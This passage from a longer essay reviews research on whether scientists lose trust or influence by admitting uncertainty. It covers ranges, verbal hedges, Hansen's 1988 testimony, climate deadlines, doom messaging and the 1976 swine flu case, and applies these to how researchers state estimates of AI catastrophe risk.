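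Suppose a listener hears an employee say 20% and thinks the employee is equally likely to have added or subtracted 10 points. The employee's real belief is then 10% or 30%. If those beliefs are equally common among employees, the listener's best guess is still 20%, though she is less sure of it. If the 10% belief is three times as common, her best guess is 15%. The number is still informative to a listener who holds both suspicions, but people may hold only one. A sceptic can assume the employee raised the number as advertising and infer 10%, while a worried listener assumes the employee lowered it out of corporate caution and infers 30%.

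Actions are ambiguous in the same way. When AI company employees asked in *Pacing the Frontier* for ways to control the pace of development, a sympathetic reader could see them as acting against their own financial interest, and a hostile one could see them as trying to hold back competitors.

Incentives also depend on the person's job and audience. An executive may gain by impressing investors with the technology's power and by reassuring regulators that it is safe. A safety researcher may get a larger budget if colleagues think the danger is large. It helps to compare the probabilities someone gives to investors, regulators and colleagues, because a person who adjusts estimates for advantage would usually want these groups to believe different things.

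Experiments suggest that having employees disclose their shares may not protect listeners. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a study in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so they earned less than they did without disclosure. In a follow-up, some advisers exaggerated less because they expected listeners to dismiss obvious exaggeration, but a larger number made their advice worse. People also judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first.

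A second opinion from an unbiased adviser helped, but only when listeners received both opinions at once and knew which adviser had the conflict of interest, and when the biased advice was clearly biased. A television debate about AI risk rarely meets those conditions, because viewers may not agree on who the unbiased expert is. Loewenstein and colleagues warn against disclosing a conflict instead of trying to remove it. An employee about to testify could sell her shares beforehand, for example, although she would still depend on the company for her salary.

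## Does admitting uncertainty cost a scientist trust or influence?

Stephen Schneider's "double ethical bind" rests partly on the assumption that a scientist who mentions doubts will win less support. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments by giving randomly chosen groups the same claim with or without its uncertainty, then asking how much they trust the claim and the people behind it. The loss of trust is usually small, and it seems to depend more on how the scientist expresses the doubt than on how large the doubt is.

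### Ranges and verbal hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. Another added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Instead of a range, a third stated that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

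Pooling the four online experiments gave these effects, compared with stating the number alone:

| Effect on | Adding a range | Adding a verbal statement of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

These effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers differ. If you pick one person who saw the range and one who saw the number alone, an effect of −0.15 means the person who saw the range has about a 46% chance of trusting the number more, where 50% would mean no difference. At −0.55, the chance is about 35%. The −0.03 effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

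The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others read that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others did. Most participants were men, and on average they already thought well of the statisticians, so their trust may have been easier to keep than the general public's.

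Another group of BBC readers saw only "an estimated 3.9%", and the wording had no clear effect on anything measured. "Estimated" and "around" also had no clear effect in the online experiments. So a researcher who says "I'd estimate 10%" probably loses no trust, but she also hasn't conveyed to most listeners that she is unsure.

Sometimes people should trust a number less. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that someone who had assumed officials count every unemployed person should rely on the unemployment figure a little less after learning that they don't. An honest scientist adds a caveat for this purpose. It would be more worrying if people trusted the scientist less, but giving a range hardly has that effect.

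Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, suggest why a vague sentence does more damage than a specific one. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event and then predicted it. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

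People therefore seem to dislike advisers who lack confidence, but not to mind advice that allows for several outcomes. They may hear "It could be somewhat higher or lower" as a lack of confidence, but take a range as a sign that the adviser has worked out how much she knows. If so, Jason Matheny risked more credibility by telling the Senate "I don't know" than he would have by adding a rough estimate.

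The pattern also holds outside Britain. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch the virus need hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. Saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12. Results varied little between countries, although the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

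### When a range did lower trust

For *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Kreps and Kriner ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the pandemic. In one, people who saw a projection of Covid deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. Kreps and Kriner wrote that a range "may be more intellectually honest" but erodes public confidence. They still advised scientists, politicians and the media to acknowledge the uncertainty in the models, according to HealthExec's *Acknowledgement of uncertainty a must in COVID communication*.

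People may forgive uncertainty about the present more readily than uncertainty about the future, but that alone is unlikely to explain the American result. Kerr and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty on 2,309 people in the UK in May 2020. Some read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week, and others that about 591 a day would die in the coming week. Adding a range (439 to 698 for the past week, 371 to 1,081 for the coming one) didn't lower trust in either case.

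The missing best guess is a more likely explanation. In the third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, some people read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", and their trust in the figure fell by more than a third of a standard deviation. Others read "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", and their trust didn't fall detectably. Kreps and Kriner gave people a range in place of a single number, similar to the first version. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the range alone didn't make people trust the civil servants less.

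The rest may come from the setting, since Americans were arguing about Covid models along party lines in 2020. Kreps and Kriner also found that criticism of the science reduced trust more when it came from Democratic politicians, whom people expected to defend it, than when it came from Republicans. Public doubts from a well-known safety researcher might similarly discredit high estimates of AI risk more than the same doubts from an industry lobbyist.

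### Doubts without limits

These ranges all have upper and lower bounds. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, also tested uncertainty without bounds. They gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a prediction about sea-level rise. Some people read only the most likely figure, while others also read a worst case, or both a best and a worst case. Stanford News (2019) reports that giving both raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Giving only the worst case produced no such gain.

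Half of the participants then also read that nobody can measure the full extent of the likely damage because storm surges are unpredictable. This addition undid the benefit of giving the best and worst cases. Springer Nature Communities' *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* concludes that scientists should not treat all forms of uncertainty as equivalent.

AI researchers have both kinds of doubt. A researcher might put the risk between 2% and 20% and also believe that disaster could come by a route nobody has thought of. If the sea-level result carries over to AI, she gains trust by stating the range but loses that gain if she also mentions the unknown routes. If she cared only about trust, she would leave them out, and her audience would know less, like readers who remembered the UN climate panel's 2007 sea-level range but not the melting ice it excluded.

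*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "direct" uncertainty about a number from "indirect" uncertainty about the evidence behind it. A range such as "between 5% and 20%" expresses direct uncertainty. An honest p(doom) also involves a lot of indirect uncertainty, which a researcher can express by adding "this is my judgement, not a measured rate". Most experiments with ranges don't test indirect uncertainty, but *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* cites earlier work in which a label marking evidence as low quality made an infographic seem less trustworthy.

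### The combined evidence

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies in a meta-analysis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 studies had found no significant effect. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws.

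*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and examined each type separately. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting disagreement among experts left credibility unchanged but made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.12. Reporting technical uncertainty, such as measurement error, did the same, by 0.15. Dev, the hypothetical researcher who said that respected colleagues would give estimates much lower or much higher than his 10%, might therefore keep his listeners' trust but persuade slightly fewer of them.

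An average effect near zero can hide gains in trust among some people and losses among others. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that the effect varies with what people already believe. They reasoned that people who agree with a finding get little from the caveats, while people who disagree find a scientist who admits doubt more reasonable. If so, a researcher who gives a high estimate of AI risk gains most from caveats when she speaks to sceptics, and may disappoint people who are already worried. But in the 2020 experiments, people for and against immigration reacted alike to uncertainty about migration figures, so the effect does not always vary this way.

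Readers' knowledge of science might matter too. In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) had Americans read journalism that presented brain imaging either as full of uncertainty or as close to reading minds. Among readers who knew a lot about science, trust seemed to depend on whether the writer's uncertainty matched the reader's tolerance for it. Strydhorst and Landrum describe this finding as exploratory.

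Studies of humility have had more favourable results. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research*, Jonah Koetke and colleagues (2024) reported five studies with 2,034 people. Participants trusted scientists more, and were more inclined to follow their recommendations, when the scientists were described as willing to admit the limits of their knowledge. However, the comparison was with scientists described as low in humility. Participants may simply have disliked arrogance, which a scientist can avoid without listing every doubt.

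Stephen John worried that openness misleads people who think real science is certain. Explaining that it isn't may help. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes research in which readers who found an article's results tentative also tended to find it less credible, until they read a message saying that tentative results are normal in science. The commentary suggests that such a message could work better from someone other than the scientist with the doubts. (The researchers didn't vary how tentative the article was, so its tentativeness may not have caused the low ratings.)

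### Trust and influence can separate

Admitting uncertainty can reduce a scientist's influence even when it doesn't reduce trust. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* describes trials in Norway and the United States in which people read about a study of whether wearing glasses protects against Covid. Those who also read about the result's uncertainty were less likely to say they would wear glasses if cases surged. The effect on trust was weaker and less consistent, with one clear drop in Norway and none in the United States. *Navigating doubt* (2026) similarly found that uncertainty about a new treatment made people think it less effective and accept it less readily.

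This is a sensible response, since people have less reason to do something when they are less sure it works. So a caveat's effect on policy depends on what it is about. Doubt about whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk weakens the case for a pause, but doubt about the size of the risk doesn't necessarily. Suppose a legislature would act if the risk were at least 5%. A researcher who thinks 2% and 18% are equally plausible estimates still gives an overall probability of 10%, so her uncertainty is no reason for the legislature to wait unless it expects to learn more soon. Real legislators may not reason this way.

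### When confident claims fail

People tend to believe confident speakers, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic, but this tendency can reverse once the speaker makes a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in a fictional court case. An error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been sure of the mistaken point than when the witness had expressed doubt about it. After the error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible.

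Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found the same for a government official. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a Covid vaccine. For one group, the official confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective. For the other, the official said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained that the data didn't allow more precision. The two groups initially trusted the official equally. Both then read that better research had found the vaccine to be closer to 40% effective. Trust fell in both groups, but it ended 0.34 standard deviations lower in the group given the single figure, whose willingness to take the vaccine also fell more.

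The true figure was outside the cautious official's range, so giving a range protected some trust even though the range was too narrow. But the confident official also promised that restrictions would end, while the cautious one said only that they might. Some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to the broken promise.

Larger experiments found effects in the same direction. Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 people figures for a hypothetical vaccine, with or without a margin of error. The margin did little to lower confidence in the vaccine at first, and it partly protected that confidence when results turned out worse than expected but still within the margin. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read a health authority's statement that a vaccine did not cause heart inflammation, and then read that new evidence had overturned it. Trust fell less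 if the authority had admitted uncertainty. Dries told Undark, in *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), that the team studied this because of "a lot of over-claiming" during the pandemic.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how often a speaker can be wrong and still gain trust by leaving out a range. Suppose that leaving it out raises trust in her by 0.03 standard deviations when her claim holds up and lowers it by 0.34 when it doesn't. She gains trust on average only if the claim fails less than about 8% of the time, since 0.92 × 0.03 is roughly 0.08 × 0.34. The two numbers come from different experiments on different topics, so the 8% is only an illustration. It does show that a confident speaker has little to gain from leaving out a range if including one barely reduces trust.

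Other results are more mixed. Kreps and Kriner found that downplaying uncertainty can raise support in the short term, but that later reversals in the projections may shrink the gain or reduce trust in science. In one of their experiments, an alarming account of the consequences of reopening the economy raised support for using Covid models in policy by 21%. Batteux and colleagues review earlier studies whose results also differ by field. Financial forecasters who had ignored uncertainty lost more trust when they were wrong, but a study of geological forecasts found that ignoring uncertainty made no detectable difference to trust.

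For AI risk, the main difficulty is that the audience may never see the error. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun, 2013) found that people gave confident but inaccurate advisers low ratings when they could see the advisers' records. When the records were missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who sounded confident. Since no record exists for forecasts of extinction, a researcher who states hers with unjustified certainty could keep that extra influence indefinitely, unless she also makes forecasts that others can check.

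### False alarms

A warning can also lose credibility when the danger doesn't arrive, even if the warning was justified. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) studied this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants used a temperature forecast and advice to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, and paid a large penalty if they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing. When the advice produced more false alarms, participants trusted it less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing false alarms did little good, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

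Suppose salting the roads costs $1,000 and untreated ice costs $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. On nights with a 20% chance, four out of five warnings will come before an ice-free morning, even though the advice was good each time. People who heard only "salt the roads" will think the forecaster unreliable, but hearing "20%" would have given them a reason not to.

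Researchers who warn about unlikely disasters can seem wrong over the years even when their estimates are correct. If a researcher correctly gives each of ten independent dangers a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens. An audience that remembers the warnings but not the probabilities would then count ten false alarms.

### From unemployment figures to extinction

The studies in the 2026 meta-analysis differ considerably from a public debate about AI. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 27 of the 28 used fictitious texts, and almost all measured trust immediately after people read them. In 18, the supposedly certain version already contained words such as "about" or "maybe". These experiments don't show what happens when people hear a scientist's doubts every week for years. Participants were also shown the scientist's statement,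 so their trust ratings cannot test the part of Schneider's worry that reporters would never pass it on.

Few of the measured outcomes are policy choices, but one historical case suggests that caveats may affect these more than they affect survey ratings. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The official Butler Review later found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the public version had removed or obscured warnings about the limits of the intelligence. In their account of the episode, Van der Bles and colleagues say that removing the warnings greatly affected opinion and that people considered it key in leading to war. A single case can't show what Parliament would have done if the warnings had been left in.

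The ranges that people saw in the experiments were also mostly narrow. In the first unemployment text, the top of the range was 10% higher than the bottom. The top was about three times the bottom for Covid hospital care, and about 13 times for the fall in unemployment. For the middle half of AI experts' extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament, it was 48 times. People may not register how much wider the AI range is, because doubling the width of the unemployment range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was.

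The closest parallel is a study of intelligence forecasts described by Kerr and colleagues. After a terrorist attack, decision-makers found forecasters who had given its probability as a range more credible and less to blame than those who had given a single figure. A researcher who says "between 1% and 20%" about AI catastrophe will mostly be judged before any catastrophe has happened, by listeners who can choose which end of the range to remember. Van der Bles and colleagues cite American research in which people's views on climate change and gun laws affected which values within a range they thought most likely.

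## Did cautious or vivid warnings do more for climate policy?

Most experiments on hedging measure what people think minutes after reading a scientist's statement. Climate change allows a longer test, because scientists have warned governments about it for decades, some bluntly and some very carefully. The blunt warnings got more attention. It is much harder to tell whether they also led to more policy, because they often came when other events were pushing governments to act.

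### James Hansen's 99%

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that global temperatures were about 0.4°C above their 1950–1980 average. He said "with 99 percent confidence" that this was "a real warming trend". The transcript (Hansen 1988, in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*) shows that he applied the 99 percent only to that claim. He expressed "a high degree of confidence", without giving a number, that greenhouse gases were the cause. He also said that some detailed signs of greenhouse warming were "at best just beginning to emerge", and that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

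In a draft memoir chapter titled *1988*, Hansen (2021) explains how he arrived at the 99% figure. Global temperature typically varies by about 0.13°C from year to year around its 30-year average. The warming was three times that, and he put the probability of such a large rise happening by chance at less than 1%.

This is different from a 1% chance that the warming was an accident. Suppose a senator had thought beforehand that there was only a 10% chance that greenhouse gases were already noticeably warming the planet, and a 50% chance of a rise this large if they were. After seeing the temperatures, the senator should still have put the chance of an accident at 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 15%. If the senator had started at 50% instead of 10%, the chance of an accident would have been about 2%. Hansen had good reasons from physics to start high, but nobody else could learn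 those reasons from the 99% figure.

Reporters moved the number from the trend to its cause. The *New York Times*, in a passage that Nelson (2013), in *NY Times, 1988*, reproduces on a sceptical blog, had Hansen 99% certain that the warming "was caused by a buildup of carbon dioxide and other artificial gases". A report in the Press Herald gave him only a 1% chance of being wrong about this. Hansen's memoir calls the *Times* article accurate, so the change doesn't seem to have bothered him. He was unhappy that most other outlets had him blaming that summer's drought on the greenhouse effect, and he took a pair of large dice onto a Sunday television programme to explain that warming only changes the odds. (Schneider favoured the same comparison.)

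*Of loaded dice and heated arguments* (O'Donnell, 2000) reports that Hansen's testimony to senators displeased many colleagues, including some who privately agreed with him. The weather forecaster Jerome Namias was furious at the suggestion that warming was linked to the drought, and a colleague asked Hansen for a written clarification to read at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Hansen thought Namias was partly right. The model Hansen had used to explain why warming might bring more heat and drought to the Midwest and Southeast did not simulate how ocean currents would change.

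Hansen still refused to write the clarification. One reason was that Namias wanted him to deny any connection with the drought, a claim he didn't believe. He also worried that attention to even a minor flaw might reach the news and "perhaps spoil any good produced by the testimony". The first reason is a good one, but the second is harder to defend because it means leaving a mistake uncorrected to protect the testimony's effect. Hansen did respond to some of the criticisms in a paper the following year.

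### What followed the testimony

In surveys during the following months, 68% of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38% in 1981, and members of Congress had introduced 32 climate-related bills by the end of the year, according to Grist. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised in August to counter the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect".

The testimony may deserve only part of the credit. The earlier survey was seven years old, and 1988 brought severe heat and drought to much of the United States. A week after the hearing, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote in her newspaper column that reporters had caught on to the greenhouse effect "thanks to the Midwest drought" (Meadows, 1988). Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, likewise argues that scientists' claims attracted little public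 attention until the drought frightened people, and that audiences became less receptive as the fear faded. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, also lists worries about the ozone hole as a cause. The weather and the testimony may not have been fully independent, since O'Donnell repeats an account in which Senator Timothy Wirth waited for a forecast of extreme heat before calling the hearing.

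Earlier alarming warnings, made without a drought, drew only brief interest. Hansen's research put the greenhouse effect on the front page of the *New York Times* in 1981, and in 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned of possible catastrophe in a report he had helped with. Yet press coverage was falling by 1984, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). The comparison with 1988 is rough, because that year Hansen also made a stronger claim, that the warming had already arrived, and its effect can't be separated from the drought's.

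Hansen's testimony may have given the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, a larger audience, but it didn't cause governments to plan one. People sometimes credit the testimony with the panel's creation later in 1988, and O'Donnell traces a path from the hearing through a large climate conference in Toronto, which began four days afterwards. But in May 1987, more than a year before Hansen spoke, the executive council of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had already asked for an intergovernmental body to assess climate change (Skodvin, *Origin and Design*). The council's resolution agreeing to set up the panel, WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988), cites earlier decisions by UN bodies and doesn't mention Hansen.

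### When caution leaves out the bad news

Hansen later argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) that other scientists' caution was itself dangerous. He accepted that caution has merits but thought it was keeping the public from hearing about a potentially large rise in sea level. Because ice sheets and oceans respond slowly, people may no longer be able to stop the rise by the time the evidence is overwhelming. He wanted a panel of leading scientists to hear the evidence and promptly publish a report in plain language.

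Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call this habit "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that it comes from scientific norms such as restraint, dispassion and moderation, which make a dramatic conclusion feel unscientific even when the evidence supports it. Their cases include predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and of the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. If they are right, scientists can lower their estimates without intending to influence anyone.

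Some climate forecasts have proved too cautious. Pieuvre, a Canadian science news site, describes a 2008 analysis by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr, who found that the sea had risen more than scientists predicted in two of the IPCC's first three reports. A 2009 review of hundreds of climate studies found several subjects on which scientists had underestimated what would happen and none on which they had overestimated it.

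Temperature projections did better. The Environmental Defense Fund reports that several institutions have compared projections published between 1973 and 2013 with later observations, and that all the projections were reasonably accurate about warming from 1970 to 2016. Hansen's 1988 study was among them. When a newspaper article accused climate scientists of completely underestimating the problem, the researcher Alexis Berg replied on Science Feedback that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

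Both findings can be true because scientists understood how greenhouse gases warm the air much better than how ice sheets break up. When they left out ice processes they couldn't quantify, as the IPCC did in its 2007 sea-level range, their estimates of sea-level rise tended to come out too low.

Suppose a scientist thinks there is an 80% chance that the sea will rise by half a metre and a 20% chance that a collapsing ice sheet will make it two metres. If she reports only "about half a metre", she will probably be right, but a city that plans for that figure faces a one in five chance of disaster. She sounds cautious because she has left out the alarming possibility, which a full statement of her uncertainty would include. Including it would probably not reduce trust in her much, since Howe and colleagues found that Americans trusted scientists more after reading both the best and the worst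 case for sea-level rise.

A "cautious" scientist can be one who admits doubt or one who avoids drama, and these two kinds of caution may lead to opposite choices about what to mention. Hansen, like Brysse and colleagues, objects to avoiding drama. That objection gives an AI researcher who puts a risk at 10% no reason to say 20%, but it does give her a reason to mention a 2% chance of extinction that she would rather not discuss.

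### Twelve years, and other deadlines

In an October 2018 special report, the IPCC concluded that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. (The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three.) News outlets turned this conclusion into a warning that the world had 12 years left to avoid catastrophe.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the 12-year figure to the report's range of 12 to 34 years after 2018. The slogan kept only the early end of that range and presented 1.5°C, a target that governments had chosen, as the point where catastrophe begins. Damage from climate change mostly grows gradually as temperatures rise, so 1.6°C is worse than 1.5°C but not drastically different.

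Campaigners did have a better basis for the date than the headlines suggested. The same report found that keeping warming to about 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners could accurately have said, "We have 12 years to nearly halve emissions if we want to stay near 1.5°C," and the message would still have been urgent.

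Asayama and colleagues list several dangers in the shorter version:

- Governments that can't meet a deadline may look for ways to extend it, for instance by letting temperatures pass the target and promising to bring them down later, or by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth while emissions continue.
- Declaring an emergency can help politicians justify authoritarian measures.
- When the date passes and the world hasn't ended, people may stop believing climate scientists.

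They also criticise scientists who knew that the slogan was misleading and kept quiet, and they urge the IPCC to challenge it openly.

Most of these dangers were still predictions in 2019, and Asayama and colleagues offer little evidence that they had already happened. Expired deadlines were a real problem, though. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to act, and that if emissions kept rising beyond 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". When the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" People who had believed the deadline could conclude that it was too late to bother, and skeptics could cite it as another false alarm.

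The slogan may also have done some good. Asayama and colleagues say that the headlines sparked widespread calls for radical action, mentioning the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion, the proposed Green New Deal in the United States and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. However, Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike in August 2018, two months before the report. Much of this was also protest, proposals and declarations, which don't limit emissions until a government passes more binding measures.

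Some scientists also contributed to a similar confusion about an emissions scenario called RCP8.5. Modellers designed it to explore a future with very high emissions, in which the world warms by almost 5°C by 2100. Researchers and journalists often presented it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it would require about a fivefold increase in coal use this century, and that existing policies pointed to roughly 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario that year because total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it. That is a good reason to use it for the near term, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone will burn so much coal in 2080.

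In 1988, Hansen had also called the highest of his three scenarios "business as usual", but Skeptical Science notes that the middle one turned out closest to reality. Calling an extreme scenario "business as usual" presents a conditional estimate as a forecast. A researcher would make the same mistake with AI if she reported experts' 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 without saying that it was conditional on rapid AI progress.

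### Doom messages in 63 countries

Unlike historical cases, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) had a control group. Between July 2022 and July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers had decided not to deceive anyone, so this message tested vivid framing rather than exaggeration.

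They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate tip on social media, and effort on a dull task. In the task, people picked out certain numbers on up to eight pages, and each page they completed funded the planting of one real tree.

The doom message raised people's willingness to share by 12.1% over the control group, the most of the 11. But it reduced the number of trees planted. It also lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. They were probably a minority, since the average was 85.7. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

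The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so people may have run out of patience before the planting task rather than despaired. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages, not including the doom message, now appeared to increase planting.

If warnings about AI work similarly, a frightening one will spread widely and may put off some of the people who most need persuading. Vlasceanu and colleagues also describe a linked experiment in which academics predicted some of the results for American participants. The academics beat the public at predicting effects on belief and policy support, but nobody could accurately predict effects on tree planting. This weakens the argument that researchers should adjust their estimates for effect, because they would need to know what the effect will be.

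Scientists might also worry that campaigning will damage their credibility. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a co-author recounts in The Conversation. The post took one of six forms, from describing a finding to recommending a particular policy. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* reports that most of the 1,235 participants did not find him less credible when he recommended policies. Only one of the six posts, a call to build more nuclear power plants, hurt his credibility, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. A call to limit emissions from coal plants did not, so people may have objected to the particular policy more than to the advocacy.

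Scientific American describes a 2021 survey of about 900 people in the United States and Germany, in which most respondents thought climate scientists should be more politically engaged than they were. None of this justifies exaggeration. Dr Wilson openly said what he wanted, and participants had no reason to suspect that he had changed his numbers to get it. Reactions to one post also can't show how years of campaigning would affect his reputation.

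### From attention to policy

The experiments measured opinions and small actions, while the best historical evidence is about attention. Changes in any of these may do little to get a law passed. Average support for climate policies in the 63-country experiment was already 72%, and a message that raises it by two or three points will rarely decide a vote.

Once Bush was president, his chief of staff, John Sununu, opposed an international climate agreement. In May 1989 the White House budget office inserted a paragraph into Hansen's next Senate testimony, warning that his projections came from models still under development and were not "reliable predictions". *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen, 2024) describes how Hansen alerted Senator Al Gore, and the censorship led the evening news. The attempt to make the testimony sound more cautious brought it much more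 coverage, though mostly for the scandal. Hansen also tried a vivid image, which went badly. He held up a tiny Christmas-tree bulb to show the extra heat that greenhouse gases add to each square metre of the Earth, and people told him that viewers probably wondered why anyone would worry about so little.

In 1992 more than 150 countries signed a climate convention, but it set no binding limits on emissions, and O'Donnell says that few of them kept their pledges. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did set targets for industrialised countries. The IPCC's 1995 report had cautiously stated that "the balance of evidence suggests" a discernible human influence on climate, but countries had agreed to negotiate binding targets before it came out, so its wording can't explain that decision. The US Senate had also made clear in advance that it would reject a treaty that left out developing countries, as Kyoto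 did.

The best testimony for the slower approach comes from Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 convention. Skodvin quotes him as saying that the IPCC's intergovernmental design was "in large part responsible for educating many government bureaucrats" and made them more willing to negotiate. Ripert was giving a participant's opinion, and he was praising government involvement more than the panel's choice of words. The design also gave the United States the chair of the working group on policy responses, a position it reportedly used to argue that further action wasn't urgent.

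I think Hansen's bluntness probably brought climate change before Congress sooner than caution would have, at least in a summer when voters could feel the heat. But I can't find a binding emissions limit that clearly depended on his bluntness, or one that governments failed to adopt because a scientist expressed too many doubts.

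## What happened when pandemic estimates were adjusted for effect?

Pandemic estimates can usually be checked within a year or two, while climate warnings can take decades to prove right or wrong. Later inquiries also sometimes reveal what experts privately believed when they advised the government, which can then be compared with what they said. This comparison is rarely possible for p(doom) estimates.

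### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 flu spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one man died after refusing hospital treatment and going on an overnight hike. Laboratories found a swine flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. By March, investigators knew of 13 sick soldiers and estimated that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but they found no human-to-human spread anywhere else.

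*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study the US health secretary later commissioned, reconstructs the government's response from files and interviews. On 10 March an expert committee met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. The members didn't discuss these numbers, which they regarded as personal judgement and not scientific fact.

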